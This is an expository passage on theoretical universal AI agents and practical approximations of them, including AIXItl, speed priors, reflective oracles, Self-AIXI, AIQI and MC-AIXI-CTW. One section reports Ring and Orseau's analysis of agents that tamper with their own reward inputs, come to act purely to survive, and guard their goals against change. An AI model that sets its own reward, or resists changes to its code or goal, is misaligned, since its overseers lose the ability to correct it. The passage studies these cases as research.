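The obvious design would restrict AIXI's mixture to environments within those limits and plan as before. Hutter rejected it because the agent would still have to search the whole expectimax tree. The design would also be guaranteed to beat only other agents that plan by exhaustive search, and Hutter notes that a chess program of that kind plays very poorly in any reasonable time. AIXItl instead searches directly through programs that choose actions:

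1. Write out every string of a fixed length l_P and keep those that are valid proofs, in a chosen system of logic, that some program never overstates its own value.
2. Discard the programs longer than l bits.
3. Give each remaining program the history so far and t steps of computing time. It has to return an action and a claim, a number that its expected future reward must at least equal. The claim of a program that misses the deadline counts as 0.
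4. Carry out the action of the program with the highest claim, receive the next percept, and go back to step 3.

Without the proofs, a program that always claimed the highest possible value and acted at random would win every time. Each proof must show that, after any history, the program's claim is no higher than the expected reward of its policy under the universal mixture. No algorithm can compute that expected reward exactly, but a program can make claims that provably do not exceed it. For example, it can search through environments for a limited time and claim only the expected reward it has found so far. With more time, such claims can come as close as desired to the best value.

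If programs are limited to l bits and t steps each, running them takes up to about t × 2^l steps for every action. When l is 100, there are about 1.3 × 10^30 possible programs. If each runs for a million steps, which takes a laptop roughly a thousandth of a second, a supercomputer performing 10^18 steps per second would need about 40 billion years to choose a single action, nearly three times the age of the universe. A 100-bit program is only as long as 12 letters of ordinary text. A limit of one kilobyte, still tiny for software, would allow about 10^2408 programs.

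These figures exclude the search for proofs, which takes about l_P² × 2^(l_P) steps before the first action. Hutter expects l_P to be much larger than l, since a proof about a program has to describe the program. The agent runs this search only once, but for any realistic lifetime it takes more steps than computing all the actions together.

### In what sense AIXItl is optimal

Hutter proved that, after every history, AIXItl's claim is at least as high as that of any program that meets the limits on length and time and has a proof, of length l_P or less, that it never overstates its value. The theorem compares claims, which can be far below the rewards the programs would earn. If one program would earn 10 but its highest provable claim is 2, and another would earn 6 and claims 5, AIXItl follows the second.

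Hutter acknowledges that a good program may be unable to justify its actions in the time available, and that some programs never overstate their value but have no short proof of this. He adds that a program may be bad at continuing a strategy that another program began, as a chess player may be when taking over someone else's game. AIXItl can also earn less than it has claimed. For example, a program may claim 5, and would earn 5 over the following steps, but lower its claim to 1 one step later. AIXItl then switches to a program that claims 2 and will earn only 2.

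Leike found a way to disable AIXItl completely. He constructed a universal machine that, before running each program, searches for a while for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. If it found one, it would output an impossible value. If the axioms are consistent, it never finds one and always gives the same output as the original machine. But by Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, the axioms cannot prove their own consistency. An AIXItl that uses them as its system of logic therefore cannot prove that any program's claims are safe, so it has no programs to run, however large its limits are.

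This construction bears on a disagreement about whether AIXItl approaches AIXI as its limits grow. Hutter expected that it would "in some sense", while Leike contrasts AIXItl with an approximation that "actually converges". Wyeth and Hutter take a position between the two. They say that convergence can be shown when the value function is lower semicomputable, but that the result depends on the strength of the proof system. This is compatible with Leike's example, in which the proof system is too weak for the machine.

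Leike considers AIXItl needlessly complicated. Since AIXI is limit computable to within ε, a designer could run an algorithm that approximates it and take its current answer when time runs out. This approach needs no proofs about programs, but there is no indication that its answers would be good after any practical amount of time.

### Levin search and the Speed Prior

Running every program also gives an optimal method for simpler problems, those whose answers are quick to check. For example, finding the factors of a large number is hard, but checking them takes one multiplication. Levin's search, published in 1973, runs all programs in parallel, gives each program of l bits a fraction 2^(−l) of the computing time, and stops at the first correct answer. Chedid (2017) states in *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* that if a program of l bits needs time t to find and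 check an answer, the search takes at most about 2^l × t. For a 20-bit program that needs one second, this limit is about 12 days. The factor 2^l doesn't depend on the size of the problem, so the search time grows no faster with problem size than the running time of the best program.

An agent can't use this method directly, because it has no quick way to check whether an action is the best one. AIXItl uses proofs instead. Hutter's *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* applies a similar idea to well-defined problems in general. Its algorithm looks for programs that provably solve the problem, together with provable limits on their running time. According to Chedid, this reduces the factor on the running time of the best such program to 5. But the time needed to calculate the limit has a very large factor, and the proof search adds a constant that grows exponentially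 with the proof's length. For a proof of 100 bits, that constant contains a factor of about 10^32.

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Speed Prior, from 2002, changes the prior instead of the search. It gives less weight to programs that take a long time. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, studied it along with a variant of their own, which is easier to state:

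S(x) = Σₚ 2^(−l(p)) / t(p, x),  over all programs p that print x

Here t(p, x) is the number of steps p takes to print x. Doubling the running time lowers a program's weight as much as adding one bit to its length, so a 10-bit program that takes 2^20 steps has the same weight as a 20-bit program that takes 2^10 steps. Schmidhuber's original speed prior is equivalent, up to a constant factor, to using 2^(−2l(p)) in place of 2^(−l(p)).

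The time penalty makes both priors computable. A program that hasn't printed x after a billion steps can contribute only very little to S(x), so an algorithm can stop once the contributions it hasn't counted are too small to matter. M has no such penalty, so a program that hasn't printed x after a billion steps may still print it later and add its full weight to M(x).

Filan and colleagues also proved that their variant predicts well when the source's computing time grows no faster than some power of the length of the data. If the source is deterministic, the number of errors grows only with the logarithm of the number of bits. If it is noisy, the extra loss after n bits is at most of the order of √(n log n). For Schmidhuber's version, they proved only the deterministic result. M has a stronger guarantee, since its total error is finite on every computable source.

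Both priors still take far too long to compute for practical use. In the worst case, the algorithm that Filan and colleagues give for Schmidhuber's version takes roughly 4^n steps for a string of n bits, or about 10^60 steps for 100 bits. Their algorithm for the variant takes doubly exponential time. They also proved that neither prior can be computed in polynomial time, so a better algorithm can't fix this completely. The proof applies Putnam's argument to fast programs. If the prior were fast to compute, the sequence that defeats it would be too, but the prior learns to predict every sequence that is fast to compute. A practical method therefore has to give up on predicting some of these sequences. Context tree weighting does this by considering only sources with a short memory.

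## When the agent is part of the world it predicts

AIXI's mixture covers every computable environment, but AIXI is not computable, so the mixture has no hypothesis for a world that contains a second AIXI. Suppose two AIXI agents, Even and Odd, play matching pennies forever. At every step each picks heads or tails. Even gets a reward of 1 if the choices match, and Odd gets 1 if they differ. Even's environment consists of the game and Odd, and no program computes Odd's policy, so none of Even's hypotheses describes its environment correctly. Odd has the same problem. The proof that AIXI's predictions converge assumes the mixture gives positive weight to the true environment, so it does not cover this match.

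Adding AIXI to the hypothesis class changes which agent is optimal for that class, and the new optimal agent may again fall outside it. The grain-of-truth problem is to find a large class of policies that includes the Bayes-optimal policies for that same class. Its name comes from Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer's 1993 theorem about infinitely repeated games. If each player gives the others' actual strategies a positive probability and plays optimally given its beliefs, play approaches an ε-Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain more than ε by changing its strategy.

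For more than twenty years, researchers knew only small classes that met this condition. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives an example from the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round of this game, a player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. The class contains, for each t, the policy that cooperates until step t or until the opponent defects, whichever comes first, and defects from then on. It also contains the policy that cooperates until the opponent defects and then always defects. The best reply to any mixture of these policies is also in the class, but this is no longer true if the class includes tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move.

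### An oracle for machines that call it

One program can predict another by running it, but if programs A and B each run the other to predict it, neither ever finishes. In *Reflective Oracles* (2015), Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano proposed that the programs instead call a hypothetical device that answers questions about a program's output, even when that program also calls the device.

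A query to a reflective oracle consists of a randomised machine T, an input x and a fraction p. The oracle must answer 1 if T prints 1 on input x with probability greater than p, and 0 if T prints 0 on x with probability greater than 1 − p. Otherwise it may give either answer, or choose between them at random.

Because the oracle can randomise, it can answer consistently even about machines built to contradict it. Suppose a machine T queries the oracle about whether T will print 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then prints 0 if the answer is 1 and 1 if the answer is 0. If the oracle always answered 1, T would always print 0, so the answer would be wrong. Always answering 0 fails in the same way. But if the oracle answers 1 half the time, T prints 1 with probability exactly 1/2, which is the borderline case where any answer is allowed. If the threshold were 0.8 instead of 1/2, the oracle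 would have to answer 1 a fifth of the time.

Reflective oracles also assign the probability that is missing when a machine might never halt. Suppose a machine prints 1 with probability 0.3, prints 0 with probability 0.5 and otherwise runs forever. The oracle has to answer 1 for every p below 0.3 and 0 for every p above 0.5, but its answers in between are unconstrained. In the stricter definition that later work uses, the answers switch at a single point, say 0.4. Another machine can find this point by repeatedly halving the interval, and then use 0.4 as the probability of a 1 and 0.6 as the probability of a 0. The oracle thus turns every semimeasure of this kind into a proper probability distribution, which is the same for every machine that uses the oracle.

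This freedom also keeps the oracle from solving the halting problem. Consider a machine that runs some program and prints 1 if the program stops. The oracle has to answer 1 if the program stops, but may also answer 1 if it never does. Leike and colleagues proved that one reflective oracle is limit computable, meaning that an algorithm's guesses converge to the oracle's answers. At stage k, the algorithm looks for answers to the first k queries, rounded to multiples of 2^(−k), that involve no contradiction when every machine runs for k steps. It then tries to extend these answers to stage k + 1, and backtracks if it can't. Each stage has finitely many options, so the algorithm revises each stage only finitely often.

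### Agents with a grain of truth

Leike and colleagues use the class of all environments that a machine with a fixed reflective oracle can compute. This class includes every computable environment. It also includes the Bayesian mixture over the whole class, once the oracle fills in the mixture's missing probability.

The same oracle is enough to compute an optimal policy for any environment in the class. To choose between actions a and b, whose values Q*(h, a) and Q*(h, b) are scaled from 0 to 1, the agent describes a machine that prints 1 with probability (1 + Q*(h, a) − Q*(h, b))/2 and asks the oracle whether this probability exceeds 1/2. If the two values are 0.7 and 0.6, the probability is 0.55 and the agent takes a. Ties make exact choices hard for an ordinary algorithm but not for this agent, because in a tie either answer leads to an optimal action. A Bayesian agent whose prior covers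 this class can therefore be part of an environment in the class, and it gives positive weight to worlds containing agents as powerful as itself.

Leike and colleagues show that if the agents know the game and each other's policies, every computable game has mutually optimal policies that are limit computable. Each policy is optimal even after histories that never occur in play.

Agents that have to learn the game can still fail. Suppose Even repeats heads, heads, tails forever, while Odd always plays heads. Even then wins two thirds of the rounds and Odd one third, though either could win every round by exploiting the other's routine. Both Bayesian agents keep to these routines under dogmatic priors that favour them, even though their hypotheses include the truth.

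Thompson sampling, which acts on environments drawn at random from the posterior, avoids this. Leike and colleagues prove that if all the agents use it, then for every ε > 0 the probability that a given agent's policy is within ε of its best response approaches 1, even if no agent initially knows it has opponents. The agents need not respond well after histories they never see.

Cole Wyeth, Hutter, Leike and Taylor completed the case of known games in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025). The 2016 paper stated that Kalai and Lehrer's theorem applies to Bayesian agents with a reflective oracle, but did not construct the beliefs that the theorem requires. The 2025 paper constructs a strategy ζ that belongs to the class and, for any chosen strategy in the class, assigns every sequence of actions at least a fixed positive fraction of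 the probability which that strategy assigns it. If each player models every opponent as ζ and responds optimally, their play in any known, infinitely repeated computable game comes close to that of an ε-Nash equilibrium with probability one.

In matching pennies, players who care mostly about the next reward therefore end up choosing heads about half the time. This is surprising because an agent that maximises expected reward never has a reason to randomise. The randomness comes from the oracle, which may answer at random when the two actions have equal values.

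Two older theorems seemed to rule out such a result. The first is John Nachbar's proof that no class of strategies can satisfy four plausible conditions together. One of these conditions is that every randomised strategy has a deterministic counterpart in the class, which takes only actions that the randomised strategy takes with more than some fixed probability. The reflective class violates this condition. A strategy that does the opposite of machine number t at step t has no such counterpart, because every deterministic strategy in the class is one of these machines and so differs from that strategy at some step.

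Dean Foster and Peyton Young proved that after adding small random amounts, drawn from a continuous range, to players' rewards, two actions almost never have exactly the same value. Rational players then stop randomising, so they cannot predict each other correctly while playing optimally. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their class excludes such arbitrary changes because it is countable, and that the oracle can fill in missing probability so that the two values are exactly equal. The reply is correct, but the equilibrium then depends on the oracle making the values equal.

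All players also have to use the same reflective oracle, and there are many. Wyeth and colleagues find this assumption hard to justify for players in general. It is more reasonable for an agent's model of itself, and they speculate that it might hold for members of a common culture.

### When the world can reach inside the agent

Reflective oracles let an agent reason about equally powerful agents, but the environment still cannot alter the agent's program or memory. No physical machine has this protection. A robot, or anyone else, could alter the robot's processor, its camera cable or the counter that records its reward.

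In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) remove the separation between agent and environment in two stages. They first give an agent modelled on AIXI a "delusion box", which lets it replace its inputs with any others. They then let the environment read and change the agent's program. They compare four kinds of agent, which seek reward, a goal, correct predictions and knowledge respectively.

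Three of the four agents can satisfy their goals by using the box to alter their own inputs. A reward-seeking agent that could earn 0.6 per step by working can set its reward signal to 1 instead. An agent whose goal is defined by its observations can make its inputs show the goal achieved, and an agent that seeks correct predictions can feed itself a constant signal. The knowledge-seeking agent has no use for the box, because it learns nothing about the world from inputs it has written itself.

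The reward-seeking agent already receives the highest possible reward at every step. When the environment can alter programs, the agent can lose that reward only if something changes its code. Ring and Orseau show that, under reasonable circumstances, it then behaves exactly like an agent whose only task is to survive, regardless of the task its designer set.

An agent that can edit its own program could also change its goal. Whether it has a reason to do so depends on how it evaluates the future. An agent that uses its present goal expects a successor with a different goal to do worse, so it has a reason to protect that goal. If it instead judges the future by whatever goal its future self will have, it does best to adopt a goal that any outcome satisfies.

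AIXI's policy depends on the complete history, but a stored history is part of the world, and the world can change it. Orseau and Ring (2012) show in *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* that in some environments only truly random behaviour is optimal. Suppose a lock opens when an agent presses left and then right, but the world erases the agent's memory after each press. A deterministic agent presses the same button every time and never opens the lock, while an agent that chooses each press by coin toss eventually does.

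In another paper of the same year, *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, Orseau and Ring removed the separation altogether. They first let agent and environment share storage, and then let the environment carry out all the agent's computations. Their measure of intelligence applies to an agent whose environment computes it, can modify it, and limits its time and memory. Legg and Hutter's measure, by contrast, scores a policy without accounting for the time and memory needed to run it.

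### Self-AIXI

AIXI has no beliefs about its own future actions. It works out the best action for every possible future and assumes that it will take it. Catt, Grau-Moya and colleagues, in *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (2023), replaced this search with a prediction. Their agent, Self-AIXI, keeps the mixture ξ over environments and adds a mixture ζ over policies, which learns from the agent's own past actions. After history h it takes the action

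a = arg maxₐ Q_ξ^ζ(h, a)

where Q_ξ^ζ(h, a) is the expected discounted reward if the agent takes a now and afterwards acts as ζ predicts, in the world that ξ predicts. Self-AIXI maximises only over the present action and averages over the later ones. Game-playing programs such as AlphaZero use a related method, training a network to predict the moves that a search would choose, so that the search can concentrate on them.

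For example, suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between two doors. The left door gives a reward of 0.6 whatever the agent does next. The right door leads to two buttons, one of which gives a reward of 1 and the other 0. If ζ predicts that the agent will press the good button half the time, the right door seems to be worth 0.5, so the agent goes left. Behind the right door it would in fact press the good button every time, because that choice takes no planning. Each press would raise the probability ζ assigns to good presses in future, and once that probability exceeded 0.6, the agent would prefer the right door. But the agent may never choose the right door, in which case ζ never gets this evidence.

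Catt and colleagues state that Self-AIXI converges to AIXI and shares its maximal Legg-Hutter score. To prove this, they assume that Self-AIXI's own policy belongs to the class that ζ mixes, but they do not construct a class for which this is true. They also assume that the agent is "reasonable off-policy", roughly that its predictions remain good for courses of action it does not take, which rules out the problem with the right door. Wyeth and colleagues note that nobody has shown this condition to hold for any pair of policy and environment classes.

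They do supply the missing class, using a reflective oracle to construct a version of Self-AIXI that belongs to the class of policies it uses to predict itself. They also correct the formula for Q, which in one place did not update ζ on the action being considered. With the correction, the agent treats its choice of action as evidence about how it will act later.

Kim and Lee removed the off-policy condition by making the agent explore. Their agent takes a uniformly random action with a small probability τ, so with four actions, any three-step course of action has probability at least (τ/4)³. The agent's prediction errors, averaged over what it actually does, shrink to zero, so they also shrink to zero for any course of action whose probability stays above a fixed minimum. Kim and Lee prove that this agent eventually stays within ε of the best possible value, where ε depends on τ. The proof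 still requires the agent's policy to be in its own class.

### AIQI: predicting returns without a model of the world

Self-AIXI still needs a model of the environment. Kim and Lee's main agent, AIQI ("Universal AI with Q-Induction"), presented in February 2026, predicts directly how much reward will follow each action, without modelling the environment. They describe it as the first "model-free" agent with a proof of asymptotic ε-optimality in general reinforcement learning.

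AIQI predicts its return, the discounted sum of the next H rewards. It scales this sum to lie between 0 and 1 and rounds it down to one of M levels. With M = 10, for instance, a return of 0.47 becomes 0.4. AIQI makes its predictions with a Bayesian mixture over return-predictors, which are rules that give a probability for each level. The mixture learns from the returns that followed earlier actions.

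The agent can't compute a return until later rewards arrive. If H is 3, the return for step 12 depends on the rewards at steps 12, 13 and 14, so the agent doesn't have it yet at step 13. Kim and Lee therefore insert returns into the history only every N steps, where N is at least H. If N is 4, the agent at step 13 uses a copy of its history with returns inserted at steps 1, 5 and 9, each between the action and the percept. The return for step 9 depends only on rewards up to step 11, so every inserted value is available. At step 14 the agent uses another copy, with returns at steps 2, 6 and 10. There are N such copies, each with its own mixture.

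AIQI computes the expected return of each action and takes the action with the highest, except that with probability τ it picks one uniformly at random (an ε-greedy rule). It never simulates the future. But its returns depend on its own behaviour, so better actions raise the returns it learns to predict, and these predictions in turn improve its choices.

Kim and Lee prove that for any ε above zero, suitable settings make AIQI strongly asymptotically ε-optimal, meaning that with probability one, the gap to the best possible value eventually stays at ε or less, up to an arbitrarily small margin. For γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, their conditions allow random actions at most once in 1,000 steps and require at least 1,000 return levels, a return horizon (H) of 66 steps and 104 separate mixtures (N). N exceeds H only so that the proof can add up the losses from single imperfect choices over the next N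 − H + 1 steps, here 39. Later rewards carry less than 2 per cent of the total weight.

The same settings bring AIQI within ε of the best value under AIXI's mixture. If several AIQI agents share a world, they converge to an ε-Nash equilibrium. But AIQI keeps trying every action, including dangerous ones. With four actions and τ = 0.001, it takes each action on average at least once every 4,000 steps.

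All these results depend on a grain-of-truth condition, which requires each mixture to include the true distribution of returns under AIQI's own policy. This is circular because that policy depends on the mixtures. AIQI faces this kind of circularity even when it is alone, whereas AIXI faces it only when the world contains something like itself. Kim and Lee solve it with a reflective oracle, which has to break ties at random. Their agent needs this oracle even though it has no model of the world.

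AIQI also lacks AIXI's self-optimising property, so it may fail to learn optimal behaviour from a history that another policy produced, even when some agent could. In Kim and Lee's counterexample, an episode ends with a reward of 1 if the agent takes action 1 at every step, 0 if it starts with action 1 but later deviates, and a small reward, say 0.2, if it starts with any other action. The policy that produced the history often starts with action 1 but then completes the sequence only one time in ten. AIQI learns that starting with action 1 returns 0.1 on average, so it prefers to start with another action and get 0.2. An agent that had learned the rules would complete the sequence and get 1.

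Kim and Lee also built a computable version, AIQI-CTW, which predicts returns by context tree weighting, a fast Bayesian method that uses a limited number of recent bits. They compared it with MC-AIXI-CTW, which predicts percepts with the same method and plans by sampling possible futures. The tasks included rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that repeats rock after winning with it and otherwise plays at random; Kuhn poker, a two-player game with three cards; and a grid in which the agent has to find a goal square.

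| Setting | Rock-paper-scissors | Kuhn poker | 4 × 4 grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return horizon H (N is the same) | 4 | 2 | 12 |
| Return levels M | 9 | 9 | 13 |
| Context length in bits, both programs | 32 | 42 | 96 |
| Sampled futures per action, MC-AIXI-CTW | 200 | 200 | 40 |
| Steps, AIQI-CTW | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Steps, MC-AIXI-CTW | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

AIQI-CTW starts with almost entirely random actions and lowers their rate to a minimum of 1 per cent. Over eight runs per task, it outperformed MC-AIXI-CTW on all three tasks within the limited computing time, because it takes far less time over each decision. To keep the running time manageable, Kim and Lee had shortened the runs of MC-AIXI-CTW and reduced its sampling in the grid. They acknowledge that MC-AIXI-CTW can reach optimal performance with orders of magnitude more computation. The comparison is therefore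 evidence that AIQI-CTW needs less computation, but not that it ends up with a better policy. The theorems do not cover AIQI-CTW, since it sets N equal to H and nothing ensures that its predictors include the true distribution.

### Beliefs about universes that contain the agent

Self-AIXI keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the world. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Alexander Meulemans, Rajai Nasser and colleagues at Google and elsewhere, November 2025) combines them. Its agents hold beliefs about whole "universes", each of which generates both the agent's actions and its percepts, so an agent can treat its own action as evidence about the rest of the world, including other agents.

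This matters when an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself. Suppose mutual cooperation gives each player 0.6 and mutual defection 0.2, while a lone defector gets 1 and the other player 0. For any fixed probability that the copy cooperates, defecting has the higher expected payoff. But suppose the agent believes the copy will match its action with probability c, whichever action it takes. Cooperating then has an expected payoff of 0.6c and defecting 0.2c + (1 − c), so cooperating is better whenever c is above about 0.71. Philosophers call this way of choosing evidential decision theory. Causal decision theory counts only what an action brings about, and recommends defecting.

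The blindfolded walker in the corridor was wrong to treat a choice of door as evidence about the lamp, because the two were unconnected. When two agents are copies of one program, however, each one's choice is evidence about the other's, even though neither affects the other. Meulemans and colleagues argue that such similarities are common, because agents can share an origin, as AI systems built on the same base model do, or arrive separately at similar solutions. They prove that a Solomonoff prior over universes always makes the agent's policy informative about its environment. A universe containing two similar agents has a shorter description than one containing two unrelated agents, because a program can reuse the code.

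If the agents' beliefs contain a grain of truth, the agents converge to a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each policy is nearly the best response to the agent's own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its actions and others' are related. Reflective oracles again supply a class with a grain of truth, and it includes all computable universes. The equilibrium is called subjective because agents may never test some of these beliefs. For example, two agents that always cooperate learn to predict cooperation, but neither observes whether its own defection would have changed what the other did. The paper also defines an embedded equilibrium based on the true similarities between agents, but its general convergence result is for the subjective kind.

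### Agents smaller than their world

Reflective oracles put agents inside their world by giving them more than ordinary computing power, whereas Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) consider agents with too little in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*. The big world hypothesis holds that the world is bigger than any agent in it, so an agent may lack the capacity for a fixed optimal policy and do better to keep adapting. Earlier work imposed this limit on capacity by restricting an agent's memory or computation, while Lewandowski and colleagues derive it from the agent being embedded in the world.

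Lewandowski and colleagues consider an environment that can run any program and whose small parts all change according to the same local rule. One example is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its eight neighbours. An agent is an automaton that occupies finitely many cells, and the same rule carries out its computations. Predicting a single cell's colour 100 steps ahead with certainty can require the current colours of a 201-by-201 square, which has more than 40,000 cells. An agent can grow, but it always remains a finite part of the infinite grid. The researchers prove that if the agent interacts with the rest of the world only through its inputs and outputs, its situation is equivalent to acting in a partially observable MDP with infinitely many states.

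This setting does not require reward. The paper instead proposes "interactivity", which is high when an agent's future behaviour is complex on its own but predictable from its past experience. Repetitive behaviour scores low because it is simple, and random behaviour scores low because past experience does not help to predict it. The agent's capacity limits its interactivity, and an agent that stops learning is suboptimal.

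In experiments with a learning algorithm that seeks interactivity, larger deep linear networks sustained more of it, while deep nonlinear networks, the kind in general use, had difficulty sustaining it. Interactivity is therefore a useful test of whether a system can keep learning, but it does not replace AIXI's standard of good behaviour, because an agent could score well without achieving anything its designer wanted.

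## Programs that approximate AIXI directly

A program that runs on a real computer has to consider fewer worlds and plan less thoroughly than AIXI does. *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009) introduced the first practical program of this kind, MC-AIXI-CTW. It keeps the structure of the AIXI equation but replaces the mixture over all programs with context tree weighting, a prediction method that Willems, Shtarkov and Tjalkens published in 1995. It also replaces the exhaustive search through possible futures with a sampling method called ρUCT. Unlike AIXItl, the agent runs on an ordinary workstation.

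### Averaging over every short-memory model

Context tree weighting predicts bits, so the program first writes actions and percepts as bits. Each hypothesis is a tree that sorts histories by their most recent bits. If the maximum depth is two, there are five such trees. The smallest has one leaf and groups all histories together, while the largest has four leaves, one for each combination of the last two bits.

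Each leaf counts the zeros and ones that have followed its context. After *a* zeros and *b* ones, it assigns a probability of (*b* + 1/2)/(*a* + *b* + 1) to the next bit being 1. This probability starts at 1/2 in a new leaf and rises to 3/4 after one 1 and to 5/6 after two. The probability of two ones in a row at a new leaf is 1/2 × 3/4, or 3/8.

Suppose the data are 11001100, preceded by 00, which serves only as context. Predicting this pattern takes two bits of memory. A tree's starting weight depends on its size. Recording whether a node splits takes one bit, but nodes at the maximum depth can't split, so they need no bit. The single leaf takes one bit and has a weight of 1/2, and each of the other trees takes three bits and has a weight of 1/8.

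| Bits the tree uses | Starting weight | Probability of the eight bits | Weight afterwards | Probability that a 1 comes next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 0.0011 | 0.14 | 1/2 |
| The last bit | 1/8 | 0.0005 | 0.02 | 1/2 |
| The last bit, and the one before it if the last is 0 | 1/8 | 0.0033 | 0.11 | 5/6 |
| The last bit, and the one before it if the last is 1 | 1/8 | 0.0033 | 0.11 | 1/2 |
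| The last two bits | 1/8 | 0.0198 | 0.63 | 5/6 |

The mixture gives a 1, the correct continuation, a probability of about 0.75.

Listing the trees soon becomes impossible. There are 26 with a maximum depth of three, more than 450,000 with a depth of five, and with a depth of 32, the smallest that Veness and colleagues used, their number has about 760 million digits. Context tree weighting still computes the exact average. It stores a single full tree with counts at every node, not only at the leaves, and works upwards from the deepest nodes:

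P(node) = ½ · P_own(node) + ½ · P(child 0) · P(child 1)

P_own is the probability of the bits seen at that node according to the node's own counts. The deepest nodes have no children, so their P equals P_own, which is 3/8 for each of the four in the example. The node for "the last bit is 0" has counts of two zeros and two ones, so its P_own is 0.023. Averaging this with 3/8 × 3/8 gives P = 0.082, and the node for "the last bit is 1" has the same P. At the root, P_own is 0.0011, and averaging it with 0.082² gives P = 0.0039, which is also the weighted sum of the five probabilities in the table.

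The first term of the formula covers all trees that stop at the node, and the second covers those that split there. Multiplying the children's values pairs every possible subtree on one side with every possible subtree on the other, just as expanding (a + b)(c + d) gives all four products. A new bit changes the counts only along one path from the root to a deepest node, so at depth 32 an update affects 33 nodes.

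Veness and colleagues made two changes for use in an agent. Bits that encode actions become part of the context but never change the counts, so the program treats actions as inputs rather than evidence, as AIXI does. The program also keeps a separate tree for each bit of the percept, because reward bits and observation bits mean different things.

If the next percept follows a fixed rule based only on the last few steps, and the trees are deep enough, the total expected squared error grows only logarithmically with the number of steps, so the average error per step goes to zero. Veness and colleagues also argue that the agent's average reward approaches the optimum if no mistake is permanent, though they acknowledge that this argument is not completely rigorous.

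### Sampling possible futures

In one of the test tasks, a 4 × 4 grid, the agent has four actions and can receive two different percepts at each step. Looking 12 steps ahead exhaustively would mean examining 8^12 futures, about 69 billion. MC-AIXI-CTW samples 500 instead. Its planner, ρUCT, extends a method that had already proved effective in programs for the board game Go. It gradually builds a partial tree of futures, and each simulation has four phases:

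1. **Selection.** Starting from the real history, the planner moves down the tree. It chooses actions by the rule below and draws each percept from the context-tree mixture.
2. **Expansion.** When it reaches a history that isn't in the tree yet, it adds a node for it.
3. **Simulated play.** From there it takes random actions until it reaches the horizon, again drawing percepts from the mixture.
4. **Update.** It adds up the rewards and uses the total to revise the average return of every node it passed through.

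In the selection phase, the planner takes the action a with the largest value of

V̂(ha) + C · √(ln T(h) / T(ha))

where V̂(ha) is the average simulated return after taking a at history h, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. T(h) and T(ha) count the simulations that have passed through h and through that action, and the constant C controls how much the planner explores. Suppose one action has averaged 0.6 over 80 simulations and another 0.5 over 20. With C = 1 their scores are 0.84 and 0.98, so the planner tries the second. With C = 0.1 they are 0.62 and 0.55, and it stays with the first. The tree therefore grows deepest where the returns look best. With a suitable C and unlimited simulations, the estimates converge to the values that an exhaustive search with the same model would find.

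The program updates the mixture's weights along each simulated future and reverses the updates afterwards. A plan can therefore account for what the agent would learn from an action, which is how AIXI comes to explore. However, the horizons in the experiments were only 2 to 12 steps. In the earlier example with actions L and R, a horizon of 12 justifies trying R only if the world in which R is better has a weight above 1/13. Veness and colleagues therefore added random actions, which become rarer over time.

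### Results on small games

Veness and colleagues let the agent explore while learning, then measured its average reward over 5,000 steps without exploration. In the Tiger task, one door hides a tiger (−100) and the other hides gold (+10). Listening gives a reward of −1 and identifies the correct door 85 per cent of the time. In the extended version, the gold gives a reward of 30, but the agent can listen only while seated and must stand up before opening a door. The table shows the resources with which the agent came close to optimal play. The last column gives the score when a simpler planner replaced ρUCT. This planner runs the same number of simulations but builds no search tree, and it chooses every action after the first in each simulation at random.

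| Task | Steps of experience | Simulations per action | Seconds per action | Average reward | With the simpler planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor of four cells | 5,000 | 250 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Cheese maze | 2,500 | 500 | 0.5 | 1.28 | 1.25 |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 25,000 | 10.6 | 1.12 | 1.11 |
| Extended Tiger | 50,000 | 25,000 | 12.6 | 3.97 | −0.97 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 25,000 | 500 | 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
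| Noughts and crosses, random opponent | 500,000 | 2,500 | 4.1 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 10,000 | 5,000 | 2.5 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Kuhn poker | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

In rock-paper-scissors, the opponent always repeats rock after winning with it, so the best strategy is to play scissors until rock wins and then play paper. This earns an average of 0.25 per round, which the agent achieved. In Kuhn poker, a player in the agent's position can average at most 1/18, or about 0.056, against an opponent that plays an equilibrium strategy, and the agent's score also rounds to 0.056.

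The simpler planner did almost as well on most tasks, so those tasks mainly tested whether the agent had learned an accurate model. Extended Tiger is the exception, because the agent gains nothing unless it listens, stands up and opens a door in that order.

MC-AIXI-CTW matched or beat two rival programs on all eight tasks. U-Tree, from 1996, divides histories into states and splits a state when a statistical test suggests that this would improve its predictions of reward. No public version existed, so Veness and colleagues wrote their own and tuned it for each task. It learned well but ran slowly, completing only about 50,000 steps in two days. Active-LZ, which builds its tree with a method from data compression, needed much more experience. It could not play noughts and crosses in a reasonable time because it has to go through every possible percept at each step.

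The largest test was a version of Pac-Man with about 10^60 possible states. The agent observed only nearby walls, the directions in which ghosts or food were visible, and whether it could smell food. It learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts, and it improved with both more experience and more simulations. It did not learn to chase ghosts after eating a power pill, and it sometimes behaved erratically in long corridors with no food or ghosts in view.

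### What a window of recent bits leaves out

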